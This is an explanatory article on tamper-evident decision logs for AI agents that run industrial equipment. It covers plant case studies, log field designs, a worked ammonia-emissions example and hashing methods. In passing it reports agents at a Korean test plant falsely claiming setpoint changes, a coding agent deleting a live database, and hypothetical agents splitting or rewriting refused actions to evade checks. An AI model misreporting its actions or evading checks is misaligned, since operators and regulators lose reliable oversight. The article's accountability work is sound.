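# Decision logs for AI systems that control physical equipment, and their use in environmental and industrial accountability

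## What is a decision log, and which machines need one?

A decision log is a time-ordered record of what an automated system observed, decided, commanded and caused. It matters most where software controls physical equipment, because a wrong command can release gas, spoil a batch or injure someone, and the physical evidence may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

For decades most of this control followed fixed rules that engineers wrote out. Some companies that run the equipment have now given part of the work to AI agents, which are software built on a learned model that chooses actions and carries them out. Nobody wrote down a rule for how a learned model chooses one valve position over another, so the company has no rulebook to hand over if a regulator, a court or the people next door later want to know why the plant did what it did. A decision log is meant to fill that gap. Most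 experience with using automatic records against polluters or after accidents comes from older, conventional equipment, so part of the case for logging AI rests on analogy.

### One control loop, step by step

The cooling plant of a large building is a good example, because *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two in unusual detail. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, put an AI agent in charge of the chillers, the big refrigeration machines that cool a building's water, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

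In a plant without AI, sensors measure water temperatures and flow rates. A controller compares these readings with a setpoint, the target value it tries to hold, such as 42°F (about 5.6°C) for the water leaving a chiller. If the water is too warm, the controller sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve or a motor that changes something physical. The chiller works harder, the water cools, the sensors measure the new temperature, and the loop starts again. A supervisory program picks the setpoints for all these loops and switches machines on and off. In Trane's plants, this program was a set of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations. The computers that read a plant's sensors and command its actuators make up its control system. Alongside it, a database called a historian stores the plant's sensor readings and control events over time.

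Refineries and waterworks have much the same layers. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, describe them in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025). Sensors and actuators are at the bottom, with local controllers above them, then the supervisory systems for a single process, then site-wide systems such as data historians.

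AI can enter a control system at several points. It may only advise, with a person reading the proposed value and typing it in. It may choose the setpoints and leave conventional controllers to hold them, as in the two cooling plants. Or it may command the actuators directly. In a newer approach, AI helps engineers write the rules that an ordinary controller later follows. In November 2026, Siemens announced an agent that checks the control logic of chemical and pharmaceutical plants and builds new modules for it.

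The cooling agent shows how much can happen between a reading and a command. Every five minutes, it took in 50 values and sent back 12 settings. Before sending them, it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that respected fixed limits on the commands. For each combination, a group of neural networks, trained from different random starting points, predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that the building's managers wanted to keep within bounds. The agent calculated the average prediction μ and the networks' disagreement σ, and rejected every combination for which μ + ασ exceeded the permitted limit, with α setting how heavily disagreement counted. It normally chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalizing disagreement. On a preset share of rounds, it instead chose at random, favoring combinations on which the networks disagreed, to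 gather informative data. The building's own system could then alter the command before it reached the equipment. The team retrained the model every day.

Suppose somebody asks, a year later, why the plant ran its water unusually cold one afternoon. An ordinary data historian would contain the setpoint and the temperatures that followed, but not the 50 values as the agent received them, the predictions, or the rejected alternatives. A reader couldn't tell from it whether the model had predicted a saving, whether the command was one of the random trials, or whether the building's system had changed the setpoint before it reached the equipment. A copy of the agent's current software would not answer these questions either, because the model that made the choice was in use for only one day.

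The old rules do not have this problem. Luo and colleagues describe the Sequence of Operations as hard-coded and fully deterministic. The same readings always produce the same command, so anyone with the program and a complete set of readings can work out why the system issued a command. This suggests a rough test: a machine needs a decision log if a learned model can change what it physically does and the result affects people outside the company. A thermostat does not need one. Systems that only advise fall in between, because an investigator can question the person who entered the value but will also want to know what the system recommended at the time.

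### Debugging logs and evidence

Engineers already keep logs of their AI systems, mostly to find faults. These debugging logs are for the system's owners, who choose what to record, can delete the logs when the disk fills up, and have little reason to falsify records they keep for themselves. A log for outsiders has to be credible even to a reader who suspects that the owner had a motive to change it.

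A log is append-only if people can add entries but cannot change or remove them. It is tamper-evident if a checker can detect any changes made to it. It is complete if it contains everything that should have been logged. Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish from the log alone, because if the software never recorded an hour in which the agent performed badly, the remaining entries can still pass every test for tampering.

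*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says that an outside auditor must be able to establish what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the record is trustworthy. The paper is about agents that send e-mails and query databases, but its reasoning also applies to agents that run pumps. It proves that if a log lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, suppose a plant requires a control-room operator to approve any change to a certain setpoint. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot use it to check compliance with that rule, even if it records ten million setpoint changes.

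The same paper grades the protection of a record on four ascending levels: none, append-only, entries linked by hashes (short fingerprints of data that change if the data change), and digitally signed entries that a third party can verify without relying on the original system. Only two of the agent-logging approaches it surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Delay does not look like the obstacle. In the paper's test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which would matter in a very fast control loop but hardly in a cooling plant that acts every five minutes. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a robust audit trail of AI decisions in plants may be difficult to produce, and that regulation may require one anyway.

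### What is running and what is only announced

In June 2026, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, an addition to its industrial control system that uses AI agents to make recommendations and automated decisions when a process begins to go wrong (Honeywell, 2026). The company demonstrated it at Borouge International's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, and reported that in several pilots it made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm. The head of Honeywell's automation business spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but in the same announcement Honeywell described the Ruwais installation as a proof of concept, and Borouge International had not yet assessed whether to extend it. A year earlier, Indian Chemical News had reported in *Borouge, Honeywell collaborate for AI-powered autonomous operations* (2025) that the project was set to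 deliver the industry's first AI-driven control room designed for full-scale, real-time operation. Honeywell did not specify in its announcement which setpoints or valves the agents may change, or who can overrule them, so an outsider cannot determine what a log at Ruwais should contain.

A much better documented case is the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, where an AI agent has controlled a distillation column for years. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control-room operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The agent, from control-system vendor Yokogawa, now moves both valves itself.

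Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, describes how ENEOS gave the agent that authority. Engineers trained it on a simulator. For six months it only recommended values, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. In January 2022 it took direct control for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced the agent's formal adoption, and by the time of Sakura's talk it had been working for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance. Rule-based limits constrain its commands. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic cut-outs) stay active whatever it does, and the operators can stop it and return to conventional control. Steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual operation. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage and the figures are the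 companies' own, but the account is clear about what the AI is allowed to control and who can stop it, which are the points that matter for a log.

The staff's recollections in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* show what a log would add there. They describe valve movements that humans would never think of. During the 35 days, operators rang a colleague several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. In April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, a new version of the model took over. A data historian would keep the valve positions from those months, but the operators' doubts, the basis for the odd movements and the change of model would need a separate record.

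The environmental stakes are clearer at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) has put several coordinated AI agents in direct control of acid gas removal, the step that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. The agents act through the plant's existing control system, so its safety functions still apply. In October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way, Yokogawa reported savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the solvent that removes the gases.

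Data-centre cooling has the longest history. Google and DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that gave recommendations. Staff found these too laborious to carry out, and by 2018 the AI was sending commands directly to several data centres, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). A local control system checks each command against its own limits, and staff can switch out of AI control at any time. It is somewhat unclear whether this counts as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues, several of them at Google and DeepMind, say its core algorithm is similar to theirs. The survey also treats the two Trane sites as live experiments rather than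 a lasting rollout, which is fair because each test ran for three months.

The energy savings that vendors and owners quote also call for some caution. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted Google's 40% figure from 2016 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute, in *AI cooling optimization* (2026), warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may give little indication of what another site can expect. The Trane experiments were more careful. The team alternated between the AI and the old rules from day to day, discarded two hours of data after every handover, and compared hours with similar weather and load. Energy use under the AI was 9% lower on the campus and 13% lower at the complex. To calculate these figures, the team needed a reliable record of which controller was in charge at each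 hour.

The data-centre company Equinix now uses a learned model to adjust air temperature and humidity at several sites, including Frankfurt and Singapore. Benitez (2026) explains in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* that every proposal passes through a gateway. If a proposal would take the site outside safe limits, the gateway blocks it from reaching the local systems and sends the model feedback to discourage similar ones. This is sensible engineering, but it means the building's own records would not show whether the model had proposed a dangerous setting forty times in one night or not at all. Only a log at the gateway or in the model's own software could show this.

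Cases like these remain uncommon. Benitez writes that very few companies yet optimise physical systems with AI agents. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an MIT Technology Review Insights article sponsored by the industrial software vendor AVEVA, reports that AVEVA's product chief expects AI to stay mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks. Controlling the two valves at Yokkaichi fits that description well.

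### From the flight recorder to the ethical black box

Aviation introduced the practice of fitting a machine with a recorder so that outsiders can reconstruct its last hours. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early recorders stored little more than navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control inputs. Modern ones store more than 1,000 quantities, including autopilot settings. Industrial control systems and road vehicles also have data loggers.

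In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, called an ethical black box. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an imagined case in which a care robot fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses, and her family depends entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong. The paper models its remedy on air accident inquiries, which look for lessons and leave others to assign blame. Aviation rules can forbid anyone to use information from a major inquiry to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. An environmental regulator may want a plant's log for those purposes, so the plant's owner has a stronger motive to falsify it.

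The 2022 draft standard for the ethical black box would not protect records from such an owner. Much like a decision log, the recorder is meant to store sensor data, the commands sent to the actuators, the positions they actually reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. But the recorder holds a fixed number of records and overwrites the oldest when it is full, so it is not append-only. Each record ends with a checksum, a number computed from the record's contents with a non-cryptographic function. The checksum catches accidental corruption, but somebody who deliberately rewrites a record can compute a new checksum to match. The fields for sensors, actuators, and the robot's decision and the reason for it are also optional, so a manufacturer could comply with records that contain little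 besides the time.

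## What must each entry record?

A log's designer has to choose its fields long before anyone knows what will go wrong. Nian and colleagues start with what an auditor's finished verdict would contain and work back to the evidence it needs. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with a stated rule or broke it, r is the chain of people and components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record. Each part corresponds to one of the auditor's questions and to a condition the log must meet.

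### The auditor's five questions

To show what happened, a log needs action recoverability, which means it must mention the action and include enough detail to reconstruct it. These two requirements are measured separately because a log can meet one and fail the other. For example, a log might have an entry for every setpoint change, but if each entry reads only "setpoint changed", without a value, the changes can't be reconstructed.

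Answering "In what context?" requires lifecycle coverage, meaning a record of every phase an action goes through. In the paper's example, a policy check blocks an agent's e-mail, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log holds only the e-mail that was sent, nobody can tell whether it passed the check the first time or was rewritten to get around the rules. The same problem could arise in a plant if an agent requested permission to close a valve completely, was refused, and then closed it in four smaller steps. The paper measures both the share of phases that a log covers and the amount of activity in the gaps, because a log that misses one phase in ten may have lost a single step or a thousand.

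A reader must be able to check mechanically from the log whether the action complied with policy, a requirement called policy checkability. This is possible for rules such as "no change larger than 3 kg per hour", but not for a duty to keep emissions as low as practicable. The paper leaves such looser rules as an open problem.

Answering "Who was responsible?" requires responsibility attribution, which means a reader can trace the chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task. For example, a valve might move because a local controller commanded it, while the controller was following a setpoint from an AI agent, and the agent was pursuing a target that a shift manager had typed in. The logging tool the team tested recorded the component that acted but only part of the chain behind it.

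The last condition is evidence integrity, which means that people can trust the evidence. The other four conditions depend on it. Integrity comes more from how the system stores and protects its entries, for instance with hashes and signatures, than from what the entries contain.

The checklist is sensible, but nobody has yet used it for a complete audit of a deployed system. It also includes no guidance on how high a log must score to be good enough.

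### Why one missing field does so much damage

Let F be the set of fields a reader needs to decide a rule π, and let S be all the steps of a run whose entries could help, including approvals. The missing-field result is that if a field in F is absent from the entries of the log L on every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥, meaning that the rule cannot be decided from L.

Deciding π requires the fields recorded across S to include all of F. If a field in F appears in no entry, π cannot be decided.

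Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it is close to true by definition, because a required field is one needed to reach the verdict. It is useful in practice because it holds for any number of entries, so a company cannot make up for a poor format by logging more often.

According to the same paper, an analyst can sometimes infer a missing detail from the surviving records, but cannot recover a field that left no trace. Missing details are easier to infer in plants than in offices because physical laws relate many of a plant's quantities. An engineer can often estimate an unrecorded flow from what went in and what came out. But engineers cannot calculate whether a control-room operator approved a change or which version of a model proposed it, so those fields should take priority when storage is limited.

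### Eight fields for a software agent

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a format with eight fields per entry. The format is designed for software agents that run commands, query databases and pass work to one another. One of the paper's motivating cases is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and the settings that the model proposed to use |
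| Policy evaluation | Which automatic checks examined the proposal, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the rules in force |
| Human approval | Whether a person authorised the action, who and when, and the request that the person saw |
| Execution | The exact command that ran |
| Effects | What changed, or the error that came back |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results the agent drew on, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment |
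| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's software, tools and add-ons |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, how much authority it passed on, and where to find the matching entry in its log |

Two of the format's design choices also suit an industrial plant. It records the action the model proposed separately from the action that ran, so a reader can see whether something intervened. It also keeps the wording of the approval request, since an operator who clicked "yes" to "adjust ammonia flow" has not necessarily agreed to cut the flow by a fifth. The intent field leaves out the model's written reasoning, which is a disputed choice.

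Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one test, researchers planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the safety check that had examined the harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of which was correct, while a search on the policy field returned only the correct one. The researchers chose the failures and queries themselves, and they concede that part of the gain comes from the search software. Most of their workloads were synthetic, and the real ones consisted of 38 events from a coding agent. They also state that completeness is not a goal.

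*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a rival format, sets out twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. It is an internet draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Such a draft has no official standing and expires after six months. A choice in the format that is reasonable for one kind of agent can be wrong for another, but one mandatory field is useful anywhere. It records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. This matters because an entry written afterwards cannot prove that a check took place first.

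To protect privacy, however, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so an entry about a command contains only a hash of the settings. That makes sense for the draft's worked example, an agent that transfers £500. In a plant, the reader would find a 64-character string instead of the flow rate. The company may keep the real number in a separate system, but if it deletes that copy, nobody can recover the flow rate from the hash. The identity of the model and any human override are optional fields. A plant could therefore comply fully with the draft and still produce a log that doesn't show whether it exceeded a maximum flow.

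### What physical equipment adds

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that agents with physical effects may need to meet more than their five conditions. One reason is that a database usually reports whether it carried out a command, while a valve may stick, leak or open halfway without anyone noticing.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant where language models respond to equipment faults. For everything the plant can adjust, the simulator keeps four values separate: the value an ordinary controller requests, the value after any supervisory request from the agent, the value after any safety override, and the value the equipment delivers. In one fault, a hydrogen vent gradually loses capacity until it can open only 20%. If the pressure climbs too high, an interlock correctly commands the vent to open fully, but it still opens only 20%. A log of commands alone would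 show the correct response but not the vent's limited opening, so it would not explain why the pressure kept rising.

Even a valve that works properly can fail to produce the commanded result. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature setpoint that is within the permitted range but that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at maximum. An entry therefore needs to record the command, the position or flow that the equipment reached, and the measured result.

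Each entry also needs to record the limits and interlocks in force, because a reader cannot always work these out from the other readings. The simulated plant has an interlock that trips when reactor pressure reaches 4.00 bar and stays on until the pressure has fallen below 3.80 bar and someone asks for a reset. At 3.9 bar, it could be on or off, depending on what happened earlier. Engineers also revise limits, so a log that refers only to "the current limits" will mislead anyone who reads it a year later.

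Because sensors can be wrong, an entry should record each reading as the agent received it, together with the sensor's identity, its last calibration and any fault warning. In one of the simulated faults, the pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so the controller responds to a pressure that does not exist. Real plants often have such problems. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes language-model agents put in charge of setpoints at a Korean test plant that produces the very dry air some factories need. One of the plant's dew-point sensors reads high, and the staff disregard it. The relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly runs. A status flag can report normal operation while the drying unit goes through an abnormal cycle. In one incident, a humidity reading held at 0% triggered a cascade of shutdowns.

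Many numbers that people treat as readings are calculated. At the Korean plant, four calculated quantities depend on an assumed atmospheric pressure of 1013 hPa that nobody measures, and six depend on flow sensors that the staff are trusting until they can recheck them. If such an assumption proves wrong, an investigator has to find every decision that relied on it, so each entry must record which values the system calculated and what it calculated them from.

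If an agent receives a summary instead of individual readings, the log has to contain the summary itself. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), an AI supervisor for a chemical process runs when an alarm goes off, or every two hours. It receives a summary that software compiles from four hours of measurements, the active alarms, the current setpoints and the supervisor's earlier actions. The plant's historian may hold every measurement to the second, but if the summary left out a brief spike, the supervisor never received it.

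An investigator also needs the exact model to rerun the decision. A review of AI agents in power engineering, *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025), lists the version of the model behind each agent, the system configuration and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's "random" choices). The seed matters because a language model can give different answers to the same input. A product name and release number are not enough to identify the model if the agent retrains every day, as the cooling agent of Luo and colleagues does.

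Each entry should give separate times for the readings, the decision and the command, because a plant keeps changing while the model computes. Vyas and Mercangöz froze their simulation during each decision, but nobody can do that with a real reactor. The clocks used for these times also need to agree. The agent, the control system and the pollution monitor on the stack may each have their own clock, and if two of them differ by a few minutes, an effect can seem to come before its cause. Sharif proposes synchronising the clocks and raising an alert when one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, which is more than precise enough for a plant where control actions are minutes apart.

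Some effects arrive much later. At the Korean plant, the dew point reached its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Successful runs in which the agents had to warm the test chamber took about an hour. In an append-only log, the outcome has to go into a new entry that points back to the original. By then, other commands may have gone out and people may have intervened. In one past incident at the plant, a series of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's own server. A log limited to the agent's commands would have shown the setpoints changing without explanation. Sharif's optional override field handles human intervention well, recording the person's role or pseudonym, the reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

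### Refusals and silences

Most logging software writes an entry when something happens. As the internet draft *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) points out, such a log can show that an agent did something forbidden, but not that it had permission to act and didn't, because no action triggered an entry. B proposes recording each decision to allow or deny an action, whether or not the action follows, so that a refusal gets its own entry with the same protection as a permission. In B's experience, people keep records of refusals least often, even though those are the records they most often need.

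The Korean experiment illustrates what a log of completed actions would miss. Every command had to pass a safety layer, software that checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently intervened, and whether the change was too large or too soon. The layer wrote accepted values to the plant, read them back, and recorded every command, accepted or refused. Joo and Kim report that 61 commands reached the layer over 14 runs and it refused 25 of them. Fifteen named a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine would have exceeded the total permitted change, and one was too big a step. A log of completed actions would have shown only the 36 accepted adjustments. It would not have shown that agents tried 11 times to change the chilled-water setpoint, or that one run ended after five refusals in a row. The agents had not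 been told which setpoint they could change and had to find out from the refusals. Even a good recorder misses failures that occur before commands reach it, as happened with two more commands in this experiment.

A recorded refusal does not prove that the equipment stayed still. B distinguishes systems in which every command must pass through a check to reach the equipment from systems in which the check is only advisory, and would require every record to state which kind of system produced it. Even with the stricter kind, a plant needs to take a reading from the equipment afterwards, because a valve can drift without any command.

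Rejecting a proposed action can also do harm. With the smallest of the four language models that Vyas and Mercangöz tested, 13 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when the only check was whether the plant could execute the command. The number rose to 15 when a language model judged each proposal and fell to 7 with fixed rules. After a shutdown, an investigator will want to know which check ran and what it rejected, since the rejected action might have prevented the shutdown.

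A gap in an agent's commands is harder to interpret than a refusal. In one of the Korean runs, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its messages during that time described five setpoint changes. For four of them, it gave values it claimed to have read back. Twice it noted that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to a fault in the plant. Joo and Kim found false reports of changes in at least four of the 14 runs. A log compiled from the agent's own messages would have included changes that never happened, which is a strong argument for putting the recorder outside the agent. Sharif's draft recommends this for agents with stronger forms of verified identity, but allows others to keep their own records.

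To account for silences in the log, B proposes that a system write an entry whenever it enters a state that somebody may later need to reason about. An agent at a plant would log that it had taken control, gone on standby, begun waiting for approval or lost contact with a sensor. Until another entry follows, the last one counts as a named party's claim that the state continues. B concedes that this cannot distinguish an agent that is working from one that is stuck. A deadline helps if the company sets the rule for it in advance and bases it on how the equipment behaves. The control loops in the simulated plant take between 8 and 33 minutes to settle, so with a flat ten-minute deadline, loops that were working normally would be reported as failures.

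The log also needs evidence of the order of events. If an operator's approval matches the details of a command, which B calls correspondence, that does not show that the approval came first. One solution is for each approval to generate a single-use code that the equipment requires before it accepts the command. The code should also expire, so that an approval from last month cannot authorise a change today.

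### A hypothetical example: cutting ammonia at a gas-fired power plant

The plant, the agent and all the figures in this example are hypothetical. When a gas turbine burns fuel, it produces nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. The plant injects ammonia into the exhaust, where it reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. More nitrogen oxides leave the stack if the plant injects too little ammonia, and some of the ammonia escapes if it injects too much.

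An AI agent resets the ammonia flow once an hour, and also whenever an alarm calls on it. The plant's permit allows an average of 5 parts per million (ppm) of nitrogen oxides in the stack over any clock hour. At the turbine's present load, each kilogram of ammonia per hour removes 0.72 ppm. At 13:55 the agent reduces the flow, and over the following hour the stack averages 6.7 ppm. This is the log entry, with the two additions that the system wrote later:

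| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Times | Readings 13:55:00, decision 13:55:04, command 13:55:05; all clocks agree to within 0.1 seconds |
| Readings as received | Nitrogen oxides before the catalyst 20.0 ppm, in the stack 2.4 ppm; ammonia flow 30.0 kg/h |
| Sensor status | Analyser before the catalyst: no fault warning, calibration two days overdue. Other instruments: in order |
| Model | Version 7.3, with its configuration and random seed |
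| Proposal | Reduce ammonia to 25.0 kg/h; predicted stack level 2.0 ppm |
| Limits and interlocks | Largest change 3 kg/h in any hour; low-temperature ammonia cut-off not active |
| Result of the check | Outside the limit; flow set to 27.0 kg/h instead |
| Human action | No approval, no override |
| Command sent | 27.0 kg/h |
| Equipment response (added 13:58) | Valve stuck at 40% open, target 45%; flow 24.0 kg/h |
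| Later effect (added 15:00) | Stack average from 14:00 to 15:00: 6.7 ppm |

With the whole entry, an investigator can reconstruct what went wrong. Before the change, 30 kg/h of ammonia was removing 30 × 0.72 = 21.6 ppm, and 2.4 ppm still reached the stack, so the exhaust must have contained about 24 ppm before the catalyst. Because the analyser had reported only 20 ppm, the agent proposed a flow of 25 kg/h, which would have left 24 − 25 × 0.72 = 6.0 ppm in the stack and violated the permit. The limit raised the flow to 27 kg/h, which would have left a legal 4.6 ppm. The valve then stuck and let only 24 kg/h through, which left 6.7 ppm and caused the violation.

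Now remove the fields one at a time, leaving the rest in place.

If the entry omits the equipment's response, the investigator sees a command that should have produced 4.6 ppm and a stack reading of 6.7 ppm. The valve may have stuck, or the turbine may have begun producing more nitrogen oxides after 14:00. The log is consistent with both explanations, so the company could choose the one that would cost it less.

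If the entry omits the agent's proposal, nobody can tell whether the agent would have broken the permit without the limit. The limit would have stopped any figure below 27 kg/h, including 26.5, which would have met the permit, and 25, which would have broken it. The answer matters to any other plant that runs the same model.

If the limits and the result of the check are both missing, the log shows that the agent proposed 25 and the plant received 27. The human action field rules out an operator, so software must have raised the figure, but nobody can tell which program raised it or what rule it followed. If the company later relaxes the limit, it will also have no record of the stricter one that applied that day.

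The readings partly support each other, but each still matters. Without the figure of 20.0 ppm, a reader could still infer from the agent's prediction that it was working from about 20, but couldn't tell whether the mistake came from a faulty analyser or from a model that misjudged a correct reading. Without the earlier stack reading of 2.4 ppm, the reader would still know from the later figures that the exhaust contained 24 ppm after 14:00, but not whether the analyser was wrong at 13:55 or was right and the level rose afterwards.

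An investigator can still calculate that the analyser was reading low without the sensor status. But the overdue calibration recorded there is the only sign that the company had reason to distrust the analyser, and that will matter to a regulator deciding on a penalty.

If the model's version is missing, nobody can replay the decision, or find out which other units were running the same software that afternoon.

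The human action field in the table matters even though it records that nobody did anything. Suppose the plant requires an operator to approve any cut in ammonia while an analyser is overdue for calibration. With the field, the entry proves a violation. Without it, no one could tell from this or any other entry in the log whether the rule was followed.

Unreliable clocks could reverse the apparent order of events. If the control system's clock ran five minutes slow, the drop in flow would appear to have begun at about 13:50, before the agent's command, and the valve would seem to have failed by itself.

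Losing the later effect does the least damage here because the stack monitor keeps its own data, which an investigator can match to the log by time. This becomes harder when several adjustments overlap.

The case includes one more entry, from 14:20, when an alarm for high nitrogen oxides triggered the agent and the agent left the flow unchanged. If the system logged only changes, the log would be blank between 13:58 and 15:00, and a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had processed the alarm and chosen to do nothing, the agent had crashed, or someone had switched it off.

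## How can later changes to the log be detected?

In the ammonia example, the field most damaging to the company is the note that the analyser was two days overdue for calibration. Suppose somebody at the plant changes the note to "in order" a week after the violation. In an ordinary database, the new text can replace the old without leaving a trace. Cryptography can let an outsider detect the change, though it cannot prevent it. Researchers developed most of the techniques for ordinary computer logs, long before AI agents existed. The recent measurements of speed and cost come from agents that work in software, and none involved an agent controlling a plant.

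### From a hash to a chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different entry with the same hash.

The software has to write an entry in the same form every time, because "27" and "27.0" describe the same ammonia flow but have different hashes. Otherwise, a copy of a log could fail the check even if nobody had tampered with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues store their entries in a binary format with fixed rules for the order of fields and the encoding of numbers, because JSON, a common text format, doesn't fix these details.

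If a hash is simply stored beside its entry, as with the checksums in the ethical black box, a forger can edit the entry and compute a new hash to match. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by linking the entries, so that each entry eᵢ also contains the hash of the entry before it, H(eᵢ₋₁). Suppose a forger edits the calibration note in entry 500. Entry 501 still contains the hash of the original entry 500, so the two no longer match. If the forger corrects the hash in entry 501, that entry changes too and no longer matches the hash in entry 502. Deleting an entry or swapping two entries also breaks a link.

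A change to the newest entry can go undetected because no later entry contains its hash. More seriously, a forger with access to the whole log can edit any entry and recompute every hash after it. An agent that decides every 30 seconds produces 86,400 entries in a 30-day month. At the 48 or so microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, recomputing the month would take about four seconds. The chain would be unbroken, and only somebody who had kept a hash from before the edit could detect the change.

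### Proving one entry with three hashes

A chain is also inefficient for a regulator who wants to check a single decision against the latest hash, because the check has to run through every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events, a chain might require 800 megabytes of data, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

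Their design builds on the Merkle tree, which cryptographers already used for data that do not change. In a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry to get H1 to H8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs, so H12 is the hash of H1 and H2, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains.

```
                      Root
            H1234              H5678
        H12       H34       H56       H78
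      H1   H2   H3   H4   H5   H6   H7   H8
```

An inspector who has kept the root asks to see entry 3. The company hands over the entry and three sibling hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The inspector then does four short calculations:

1. Hash entry 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log, in that position and with that exact wording, when the software computed the root. To get an altered entry accepted, the company would have to find different data that produce the same root, which is as hard as finding two entries with the same hash. The inspector learns nothing about the wording of the other seven entries, which is useful when a log contains trade secrets.

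Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,024 entries needs ten hashes, and a year of decisions made every 30 seconds needs 21, or 672 bytes.

The company can also use the tree to prove that it has only added entries to the log. Suppose the inspector visited when there were four entries and kept the root, H1234. After the eighth entry, the company supplies H5678. The inspector hashes H1234 and H5678 together and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, and a company that has rewritten one of those entries cannot produce one.

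Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two structures. Their recorder links individual entries in a chain and builds a Merkle tree over every batch of 100. It links the batches by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the root of the new tree, Rₜ₋₁ is the result for the previous batch, and ‖ means joining the two before hashing. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next one points to a value that no longer exists.

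### Signatures and disposable keys

A digital signature shows who issued a root. The recorder signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company cannot later claim that the log came from someone else, and if it signs two contradictory roots for the same hour, the two signatures are strong evidence of misconduct. But a signature does not stop the holder of the key from rewriting the log and signing the new version.

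This matters for the four-level scale of Nian and colleagues, whose last level is signatures. The table applies the scale to a plant whose owner runs the recorder and holds its keys.

| Level | Protection | What a dishonest owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change any entry |
| 1 | Append-only | Bypass the software that enforces the rule and edit the stored file |
| 2 | Entries linked by hashes | Rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes |
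| 3 | Signed entries or batches | Rewrite the log, recompute the hashes and sign the result |

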